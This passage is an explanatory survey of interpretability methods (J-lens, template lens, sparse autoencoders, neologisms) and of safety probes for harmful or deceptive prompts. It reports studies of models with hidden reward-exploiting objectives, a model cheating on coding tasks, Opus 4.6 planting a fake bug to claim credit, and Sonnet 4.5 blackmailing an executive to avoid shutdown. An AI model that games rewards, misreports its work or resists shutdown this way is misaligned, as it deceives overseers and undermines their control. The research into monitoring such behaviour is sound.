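The J-lens interests safety researchers because it can list words that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The model had learned that the systems grading its replies gave higher scores for certain features, such as chocolate in recipes, and that it should exploit this without telling users. At the start of the model's replies, the J-lens consistently ranked "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in the J-lens list for a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens found neither in the trained model.

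They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When a user asked it for a program to check credit card numbers and the researchers started its reply with "I", the J-lens listed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". But such words already appeared in an earlier version of the model, which had been trained on documents describing the cheating but not yet on programming tasks. The words may therefore reflect the topic of the training as well as what the model is disposed to do. Nanda raises a similar concern about the model with the hidden objective, since narrow training can make a model represent the topic of that training all the time.

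A word can also appear on the list because someone mentioned it. When the researchers told Claude not to think about a concept while it copied an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared about as often as when they only mentioned it. So if a user's message contains the word "fraud", finding "fraud" on the list is weak evidence about the model's plans.

Even when a word describes the situation correctly, its role may be unclear. In one audit, "fake" appeared while Claude Opus 4.5 was reading search results that someone else had fabricated. In another, it appeared while Opus 4.6 was inserting a fake bug into a program so it could claim to have found one. A monitor that flagged "fake" could not distinguish a model noticing a deception from a model committing one.

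Researchers tested whether such unspoken words affect behaviour by giving Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. The J-lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and the model never attempted blackmail. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model stated that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Nanda points out that removing the directions also makes the model less likely to write those words while it reasons, and what it writes affects what it does next. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of recognizing a test from the effect of writing about it.

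### A small part of each activation

Each vocabulary token has its own J-lens direction, and there are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so any activation can be built from these directions in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, each in a positive amount, and call the set of activations built this way the J-space. In the middle layers, about 25 directions improve the fit more than random directions would. Together they explain at most 10% of an activation's variance beyond what random directions explain.

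The share is similar for individual concepts. To get a vector for a concept such as "lightning", the researchers recorded the activation just before Claude answered "Tell me about lightning" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the vector into a J-space part, built from 16 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance. Variance here is squared length, so in a vector of length 10, a part with 7% of the variance has a length of about 2.6.

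Two tests examined which part of a concept vector matters. In the first, Claude silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Swapping that item for another counted as successful if the new item reached the model's top five predictions. The second test used questions with a hidden step and concept vectors made from other prompts that implied the same step. The J-space part accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance in those vectors.

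| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item | Question with a hidden step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The researchers scaled all the changes in the naming test to the same size, so the remainder's failure was not due to a smaller change. The last row suggests that the remainder has its effect mostly by changing the J-space part in later layers.

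The naming results partly follow from the method, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output. The questions with a hidden step are better evidence, because the model never outputs the hidden word, "spider". On those questions, a small part of the vector had more than twice the effect of the rest.

Researchers often build simple supervised probes in the same way as these concept vectors, by subtracting one average activation from another. If such a probe has a similar composition, most of it measures information that the model hardly uses when it names the concept. The probe could still detect the concept accurately, but its direction could be a poor guide to what the model can report.

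The 25 directions don't necessarily correspond to 25 separate concepts. After Claude has read only "shark", the J-lens also lists "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When Claude reads a list of 80 words from one category, the J-lens shows nearly all of them after the first few items, including words Claude hasn't reached. When the words are unrelated, it shows only about six of those Claude has read at any time, and only one or two in a single layer. Claude seems to represent a category through the words for its members, so "whale" in the J-lens output may mean "sea animals".

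### Using a property without its name

A model can use a property whose name never appears in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, Claude supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" was not among the lens's top ten tokens anywhere in the passage. When they asked instead which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. Tests with the past tense and British spelling gave similar results.

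Line length is a clearer case because the researchers could also intervene. Claude can continue a text with line breaks in roughly the right place, so it must track line length. While Claude was continuing the text, the J-lens listed no numbers, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked Claude for the length of a line, the J-lens listed numbers at twenty positions, and the same replacement changed the answer from "46" to "65".

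Sometimes the name is on the list, but the model doesn't use it. Claude read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal state. Claude then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. "Spanish" was on the list in every case. The results were similar for eight passages.

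These differences led the researchers to distinguish automatic processing from processing that uses representations the model could put into words. They tested this by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. Claude could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. When they removed the directions over the widest range of layers, its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally. The researchers cannot predict which kind of processing a new task will use.

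A further experiment compared the J-lens with probes for the same properties. The researchers first removed the J-space part from each probe, so that it measured only the remainder. They then told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. "Python" rose by several standard deviations in the J-lens, while the probe for Python code stayed near its baseline, although it did respond to real Python code. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense raised the probe for tense by six standard deviations, but "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking. Even when a probe and a J-lens reading were labelled with the same word, the J-lens responded more to what the model had been told to consider, and the probe responded more to the properties of the text.

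For the premise of presence, this means that a model can use a concept whose name is missing from the list. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a harmful behaviour might become automatic with enough practice and no longer involve the J-space. A model working as a sales assistant that has written "only two left at this price" thousands of times might write it again without "false" or "trick" appearing in the lens output, although nobody has tested this. A supervised probe might still detect the lie from the part of the internal state outside the J-space.

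### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens can name only concepts that have a single-token name. W_U has one row per token, so the method can calculate how an activation affects the score of "injection" but not of "prompt injection". Calculating the effect on the whole phrase would require the model to have already produced "prompt". A prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, therefore appears as two separate words, and the reader has to notice that they belong together. Single words that span several tokens appear as fragments, such as "black" for "blackmail" and "phot" for "photosynthesis".

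The list also lacks grammar. Finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" on the same list doesn't show that the spider has eight legs, and finding "customer", "seller" and "trick" wouldn't show who is tricking whom.

The researchers' first remedy is the template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, Claude writes short passages that the word would naturally follow, without using the word itself. The researchers average the model's activations at the end of these passages and calculate a direction:

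t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_word − μ)

μ_word is the average for this word and μ is the average for the others. Σ describes how the numbers in the activations vary together, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot anyway. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. The result is a linear probe for whether the model is about to say this word, trained on examples written for the purpose.

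Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude answers "Russian". When the researchers swapped the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, it answered "German". They could not get this result by swapping the J-lens directions for the fragments "tch" and "beeth". On 126 questions whose hidden step was one to four tokens long, the J-lens did much worse as the step got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length.

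The template lens has weaknesses that the J-lens was designed to avoid. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate steps. It also returns a few words for many texts where they are irrelevant. Even near the end of the model, its top ten words included the word Claude produced next only 67% of the time.

A model's vocabulary also determines which concepts the J-lens can name. Nanda and two colleagues examined Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model whose tokenizer has single tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean". The J-lens showed these tokens after ambiguous text, such as a line that could be either prose or verse. Steering the model away from them made it worse at recognizing puns. Given the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the steered model praised the nutritional value of eggs. The test used only a few hand-picked prompts, and the steering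 may simply have damaged the model. Nanda suspects that models trained mainly on English have the same concepts, which the J-lens can't show because their tokenizers have no single tokens for them.

### Commentaries and a replication

Nanda's group also repeated many of the original experiments on Qwen, using 25 texts instead of 1,000 to calculate J. Their results were mixed:

- Tests with misspelled words and with questions in other languages gave similar results to the original.
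- Exchanging the item that the model had silently chosen had a weak effect in the expected direction.
- For facts with a hidden step, exchanging the answer worked better than exchanging the step, so this test did not show that Qwen used the step.
- Tests with rhymes and arithmetic failed.

Nanda suggests that the questions with a hidden step were too easy, and that errors in the experiments, or Qwen being a weaker model than Claude, may explain the failures. He is still convinced that models have a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives an approximate view of it. He expects the J-lens to miss important things and produce many false positives. He recommends it more for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

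The other two commentaries mostly discuss the comparison with global workspace theory. This theory of consciousness holds that information becomes available for report and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized systems. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see close parallels between it and the J-space. They note that 25 active concepts would far exceed the three or four items that human working memory is usually estimated to hold, but that many of the tokens probably describe the same thing. Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, are less sure that the J-space is a global workspace, because language models may not have separate specialized systems to broadcast to. The evidence from exchanging concepts doesn't depend on whether the J-space is a global workspace.

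### Descriptions in sentences

Other methods describe an activation in ordinary sentences, which can express relations that a list of tokens cannot. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about an activation. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe the activation and another to try to reconstruct the activation from that description.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that these methods can produce descriptions that are partly made up. The two models in an autoencoder are trained together, so the second can learn to use details in the description that have no basis in the activation. A description can therefore contain false statements and still lead to a good reconstruction.

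Their own version, the oracle lens, limits this risk by training the second model in advance and keeping it fixed. That model turns each phrase into a direction like those in the template lens, and a weighted sum of these directions has to reconstruct the activation. In the blackmail scenario, where the J-lens listed "black", the oracle lens produced "personal leverage over him". Its phrases explained 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5's activations, but this was measured after a rescaling, so it isn't directly comparable with the 10% for the J-space. Autoencoders reconstruct activations much better. The J-space is only a small part of each activation, so a method that describes nearly all of an activation has to put into words much that the model itself may be unable to report.

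To compare the methods in use, Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI investigator 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had represented during six conversations. The investigator could examine activations with one method at a time, and a judge scored its answers and evidence out of ten. On four conversations, it scored about the same with the J-lens as with an autoencoder. It scored lower with the J-lens on the other two, one about exploiting a reward rule (4.5 against 10.0) and one in which the model unexpectedly replied in Russian (6.0 against 9.9).

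The answer key came from an earlier study that used the autoencoder, so the test can't show how often the autoencoder's claims are false. In the second conversation, a user writes in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning. According to the answer key, the model represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". The J-lens listed no words related to Russia at those positions, and the investigator lost points for rejecting the claim. The J-lens may have missed a representation that the model could not yet put into words, or the autoencoder's claim may have been false.

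## Do models have concepts that people have no word for?

The J-lens lists only concepts with a single-token name, and even a method that describes activations in sentences has to use existing words. If a model has a concept that no common word or phrase expresses, these methods will miss it or give it the name of a similar concept. A probe will miss it too, because nobody would think to label examples of it.

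### The argument for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should invent new words, or neologisms, for such concepts. The argument has three steps:

1. *People and machines have different concepts.* Some concepts belong only to people and some only to machines. Even when both seem to have a concept, such as "sentiment" or "high-quality code", the two versions probably differ.
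2. *Understanding a model is therefore a communication problem.* People have to convey their own concepts to the model to control it, and learn the model's concepts to understand it.
3. *This communication needs new words.* A word is short enough to use often, and it combines with other words. Without "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form "houseboat".

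Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that models have concepts people have no word for, which they do not try to prove. They illustrate it with a move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing system, made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo won the game. AlphaGo may have chosen the move using a general concept, but nobody has identified one.

The third step supports less than the paper's title suggests. Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, if only at length, so new words are mainly a convenience. They also argue that existing words can mislead. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single number in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. People may assume from the name that the neuron covers the same cases as the word "sentiment", and a new name would remind them to check.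 The name of a "deception" probe can mislead in the same way, although renaming the probe wouldn't reveal which lies it misses.

### Training a new word

Hewitt and colleagues add a token to a model's vocabulary and use it in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer". They train the token's input vector until the model favours responses that show the intended concept over responses that don't. They keep the rest of the model fixed, so it behaves as before when the new token is absent.

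They first used this method to convey human concepts to Google's Gemma. One new word made Gemma much more likely to keep to a requested length, and another made its responses more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma normally tended to guess 5 and 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of naming a randomly chosen number within 100 guesses. Random guessing would have a 69% chance within ten guesses (1 − (8/9)^10). The second word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

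The researchers meant a third word to convey one of Gemma's own concepts to people. They had Gemma score its own responses and trained the word on the best and worst. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but it refused to give a recipe when they asked for one that was "extremely not" good. On average, Gemma scored the first kind of response 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2, so the word captured only a modest difference.

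In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven concepts and then asked the model, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma, what each word meant. They had never given it a definition. To check its explanations, they replaced the new word in the prompt with a description or a synonym and measured how much the model's behaviour still changed. In the table, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

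| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions work nearly as well as the words, but they may not come entirely from Gemma's knowledge of what the words mean. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, wrote each description after reading Gemma's answers to twelve questions. The questions also used the new word as an instruction, so Gemma's answers could show the behaviour as well as describe it. The researchers suspect that this happened with "like".

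Some of the synonyms seem to come from the vector's starting value. The vector for short answers began as a copy of the vector for "accurate", and the model gave "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical" as synonyms for the trained word. The vector for long answers also began as a copy of the vector for "accurate", but its synonyms included "extensive" and "lengthy", which must have come from training.

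In an early experiment, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word that it had learned from single-sentence answers. The synonym seemed unrelated to the concept, but asking for a "lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 37 to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms, though a person asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that it should be short. If models understand many words in unexpected ways, the words in a J-lens list may mislead people who read them.

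Most of these trained words stand for concepts that already have names. One exception stands for responses to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference response. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. This shows that a model can learn to produce something that English has no word for, but not that the model had the concept before training. A successful new word also doesn't show that the model has a single unit for the concept, because one input vector can set off several mechanisms.

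### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Chess provides better evidence that a network can have useful concepts that people lack. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the network's activations for concepts that the best human players might not know.

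When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares possible continuations of the game. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and one or more worse ones, and looked for a direction v that satisfied

v·z(preferred, t) ≥ v·z(worse, t) for every step t

where z is the activation at that step. They favoured directions with few non-zero numbers. Other positions in which the same direction separated the preferred continuation from a worse one then served as examples of the concept, so nobody had to label anything.

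A concept also had to be teachable and new. To test teachability, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of the concept's examples and checked whether it improved on the rest. They required the earlier version to disagree with the final one about the best move in more than 80% of a concept's positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To test novelty, they checked whether the concept's direction was easier to reconstruct from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remainder, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

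Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. One grandmaster went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

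In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king enough for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Players know each of these ideas separately, but the combination was unfamiliar. Schut and colleagues can't say exactly what this puzzle has in common with the other examples of the same concept.

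The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely because grandmasters already search for such moves routinely. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped settle the question. The researchers did make such a comparison with earlier versions of AlphaZero, which learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

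The study's implications for language models are less clear. AlphaZero learned without human examples, whereas a language model learns mostly from human writing and so has more opportunity to acquire human concepts. The method also depends on AlphaZero's ability to rank continuations, and most conversations have no comparable measure of which reply is best. Schut and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to other systems, but they did not try it on any.

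AlphaZero acquired many human chess concepts without human examples, and *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes can read many of them accurately from its activations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a less complete match in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Probes for concepts such as control of the centre reached up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. The paper concludes that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations, but those layers may still represent the human concepts in a form that the probes couldn't read, as the Othello model did with "black" and "white".

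### Do models converge?

The argument for new words starts from the claim that models differ from people, which will become less true if models grow more like people as they improve. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect models to grow less like people, because a system that surpasses people can do things that people don't yet understand. They also point out that a meaningless change to a prompt can still drastically alter a model's response.

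In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that more capable models represent data in increasingly similar ways, even if their designs and training data differ. They suggested this happens because all the models approximate the same underlying world. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested the hypothesis by checking whether models place the same items close together. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of "robin" are "sparrow", "finch" and "wren" in one model, and "sparrow", "finch" and "bat" in another. Two of the three match, so the overlap for "robin" is 67%. Averaging the overlap across many items gives a similarity score for the two models.

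*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that scores for the similarity between models' representations can rise with model size even if the representations don't become more alike. One reason is that researchers often report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models offer 2,304, so the larger models have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items to measure how high the scores would be by chance. After the correction, the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared. Larger models still agreed more on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

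In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the overall trend, because Gröger and colleagues applied it to the maximum over layers. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge beyond local neighbourhoods. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging towards.

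Even full convergence between models would not show that they share human concepts. Two models could place every animal near the same neighbours without having a boundary where English speakers stop using the word "bird". But the features that models share do seem to be more human than the rest. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* broke the representations of 162 image models down into dimensions. People found the dimensions that recurred across models easier to interpret. The paper also used the dimensions to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. Each model's more widely shared dimensions predicted 42% of the choices and its more specific ones 37%, where chance is 33%. The difference is small, but it suggests that concepts without a human name are more likely to be peculiar to one model.

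### Human categories and model categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with people. They used 1,049 items from 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how well each item fitted one of 34 categories, such as furniture or birds. They grouped each model's vectors for these items into as many clusters as there were human categories, then used adjusted mutual information to score how well the clusters matched the categories. This score is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.

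The models' input vectors scored about 0.45 on average, and their best layers about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times its size. So the models' groupings broadly resemble human categories, but the larger models' groupings were not reliably closer to them.

Within categories, the models' vectors matched people's judgments only weakly. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers tested whether the models' vector for "robin" was also closer to the vector for "bird". For most models, the correlation with people's ratings was below 0.2. The correlation was lower in the layers whose clusters best matched human categories than at the input.

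Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress information more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories by

L = complexity + distortion

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is. For eight items in two groups of four, it is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. The models' clusters had lower L than the human categories. However, the clustering algorithm chooses groups to keep distortion low, so we would expect its clusters to have lower L than any categories chosen for another reason. The result is therefore weak evidence that models and people organize concepts by different principles.

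Comparisons based on models' answers find more similarity to human concepts. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million judgments from models about sets of three objects, drawn from 1,854 natural objects. They summarized these judgments in 66 interpretable dimensions, which aligned strongly with activity in brain areas that respond to particular categories. Xinhua (2025) reports that models trained on images as well as text matched people's choices more closely. But the 66 dimensions describe the models' judgments, and a model could make human-like judgments without having an internal unit for each dimension.

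The match also depends on the kind of concept. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models' ratings were very similar to people's on matters such as emotion, but less similar on sensory and motor experience. This is mildly encouraging for words like "deception", which don't describe sensations. But two raters can agree on how emotional a word is and still disagree about which cases it covers, as Ana and Ben did about bluffing.

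### Do sparse autoencoders find word-sized units?

These comparisons start from items that people had already named. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks a model's activations down into units without any labels. In its standard form, it computes

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

where x is an activation and f is a list of numbers called latents, usually many more than x contains. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent has its own direction, a column of D, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from the active latents. Training adjusts the tables E and D and the offsets b and c to minimize

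|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second keeps most latents at zero. Researchers name a latent only after it has been learned, based on the texts that activate it. The name can still overstate what the latent does.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) found a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most tokens beginning with that letter but not on "short", although the model could spell "short" and a linear probe could read the word's first letter. A latent specific to "short" was active instead. That latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, so it contained a little of "starts with S". The paper calls this "feature absorption".

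The penalty on active latents explains why absorption happens. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the rest of the word. An autoencoder with a latent for each direction has a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points along the sum rebuilds the same activation with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. The single latent has a lower penalty, so training favours it, and the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on "short".

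The gaps can be hard to notice. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of a latent that responds to 95% of tokens beginning with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. When absorption is partial, the latent still responds, but only weakly. Absorption can happen whenever one concept implies another. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a latent for Asia that covers all of the continent except India, because India has its own latent.

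A latent named "deception" could have similar gaps. If the lie "only two left at this price" is common enough to get its own latent, the general one might not activate on it, even though it activates on other lies. The model might still represent the phrase as deceptive, in which case the gap would be only in the autoencoder. The first letter of "short" was still present in the activation, and a probe trained on labelled examples found it. Researchers now detect absorption by looking for tokens on which such a probe succeeds and the latent fails.

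Another problem is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. Researchers choose how many latents an autoencoder has, and a larger number leaves more room for such splits. So two autoencoders trained on the same model can yield different latents.

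Latents can also be too broad. The same paper describes a finding by Leask and colleagues that a mixture of a few more basic "meta-latents" can often approximate a single latent. An unnamed latent may therefore be a new concept, a fragment of a familiar one or a mixture of several, and we can't tell which from the autoencoder alone. For punctuation, one could test whether changing the comma and period latents together affects the model's output in a way that changing each separately does not. Such an effect would suggest the model uses the broader category, even though the dictionary has no latent for it.

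## Do safety probes detect a concept or the words that go with it?

A supervised probe can detect a concept that a sparse autoencoder misses, but only if its training examples isolate that concept. Harmful requests often contain words such as "bomb" or "kill", and harmless ones usually don't, so a probe can learn to detect these words and still look accurate. Companies already rely on such probes, so it matters whether they detect harmfulness or just the words that go with it.

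### Probes in use

Google runs probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, explain that using a second language model as a monitor could double the cost of a request, while a probe reuses activations Gemini has already computed. Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

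Cybersecurity is a hard case for a probe that relies on vocabulary, because defenders use the same terms as attackers. A student might ask how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, for example. The researchers measured false alarms on such questions separately:

| | Harmless security questions flagged | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Attacks missed in short prompts | Attacks missed in very long prompts |
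|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 11.4% | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Selected probe | 6.7% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The simple probe averages its score over all tokens, which works badly for very long prompts. The selected probe, a small neural network, uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. Both probes flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts, so vocabulary probably still influences them. Flash flagged even more of these questions, but it had only a prompt describing the task, whereas the probes had trained on similar questions. When the researchers sent Flash the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error are wide.

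McKenzie and colleagues introduced the idea of taking the highest average over a short stretch of text in 2025, when they proposed probes for high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake could do serious harm. Researchers have also built probes for deceptive replies and for agents that use tools unsafely.

### "Kill a Python process"

Putting the same alarming words in both safe and unsafe prompts tests whether a probe relies on vocabulary. XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, pairs safe questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with unsafe ones such as "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest for four base models (models trained only to predict text). Each probe used the average activation over a prompt's last eight tokens, and Tsatsos tested it only on types of prompt left out of its training data.

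For comparison, Tsatsos trained the same kind of classifier on the text alone. The best version used sequences of three to five characters. A second test used prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that contains 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The figures are AUCs:

| | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.88–0.93 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.73 | 0.64 |
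| Probes' advantage | 0.15–0.20 | 0.03–0.20 |

On XSTest, the probes beat the text-only classifier for every model and every group of prompts. Matching against a list of alarming words could not produce this result, so the probes must use other information, such as what the person wants to kill. On OR-Bench, the probes' advantage shrank for three of the four models, and for Llama 3.1 8B it was within the margin of error.

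When used as a monitor with a threshold of zero, the probes flagged 59–81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and 29–42% of its harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Some of the apparent false alarms may be labelling errors, since the labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process. Even so, the probes seem to respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

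The probes' scores depend heavily on which harmless prompts are used. When Tsatsos compared the toxic prompts with ordinary instructions instead, the same probes reached AUCs of 0.94 to almost 1. With only that test, they would have seemed to detect harm almost perfectly.

### "How to make a bread"

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on malicious prompts from one public dataset and harmless prompts from another. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of malicious prompts from two other datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, was usually more than 95% accurate on the original datasets.

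Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts but keep the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts. After GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of two datasets, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes also flagged 40–80% of XSTest's safe prompts. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned typical phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness.

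These experiments are good evidence about those particular probes, but they don't show that the models fail to represent harm. When the researchers asked the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the answers were 96.5–100% correct. The malicious and harmless training prompts came from different collections, so a probe could fit the labels using only phrasing and vocabulary. In XSTest, alarming words appear in both classes, so a probe has to use other information to fit the labels. That probably explains why Tsatsos's probes did so much better on XSTest's safe prompts.

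The two studies also used different measures. Accuracy depends on a threshold, whereas AUC depends only on how a probe ranks the prompts. Suppose that unsafe prompts score 3 and safe ones −3 in the training data, but −1 and −5 in a new dataset. The ranking is still perfect, but a threshold of zero now misses every unsafe prompt. Tsatsos observed a milder version of this, in which a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Some of the collapse that Wang and colleagues report may therefore be a shift in scores, which new labelled examples could correct.

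The choice of layer is a less likely explanation. Wang and colleagues mainly used the last layer, but their probes also failed on new data with the first or middle layer. Tsatsos's results on OR-Bench are closer to theirs, because training on XSTest did not prevent false alarms on prompts from a different source.

### Reusing a probe on another model

Companies replace their models often, and a probe that fails on every new version would be expensive to maintain. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to two successors: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the base model on a stronger model's written reasoning.

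The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17–35° between a base model and its successors. The AUC, however, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. A simple calculation shows why a rotation of this size need not do much damage. If the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

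where d is the distance between the centres of the curves, divided by their width (the standard deviation), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81. If the prompts form round clouds, a probe that is 30° off keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of that distance. This leaves d = 1.57 and an AUC of 0.87.

On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88–98% of the distance, more than the 82–86% that the angles predicted. Part of the rotation may have been perpendicular to the probes' weights, where it doesn't affect the score. Directions for unrelated properties, such as prompt length, rotated by similar amounts, so the training's effect was not specific to the representation of harm.

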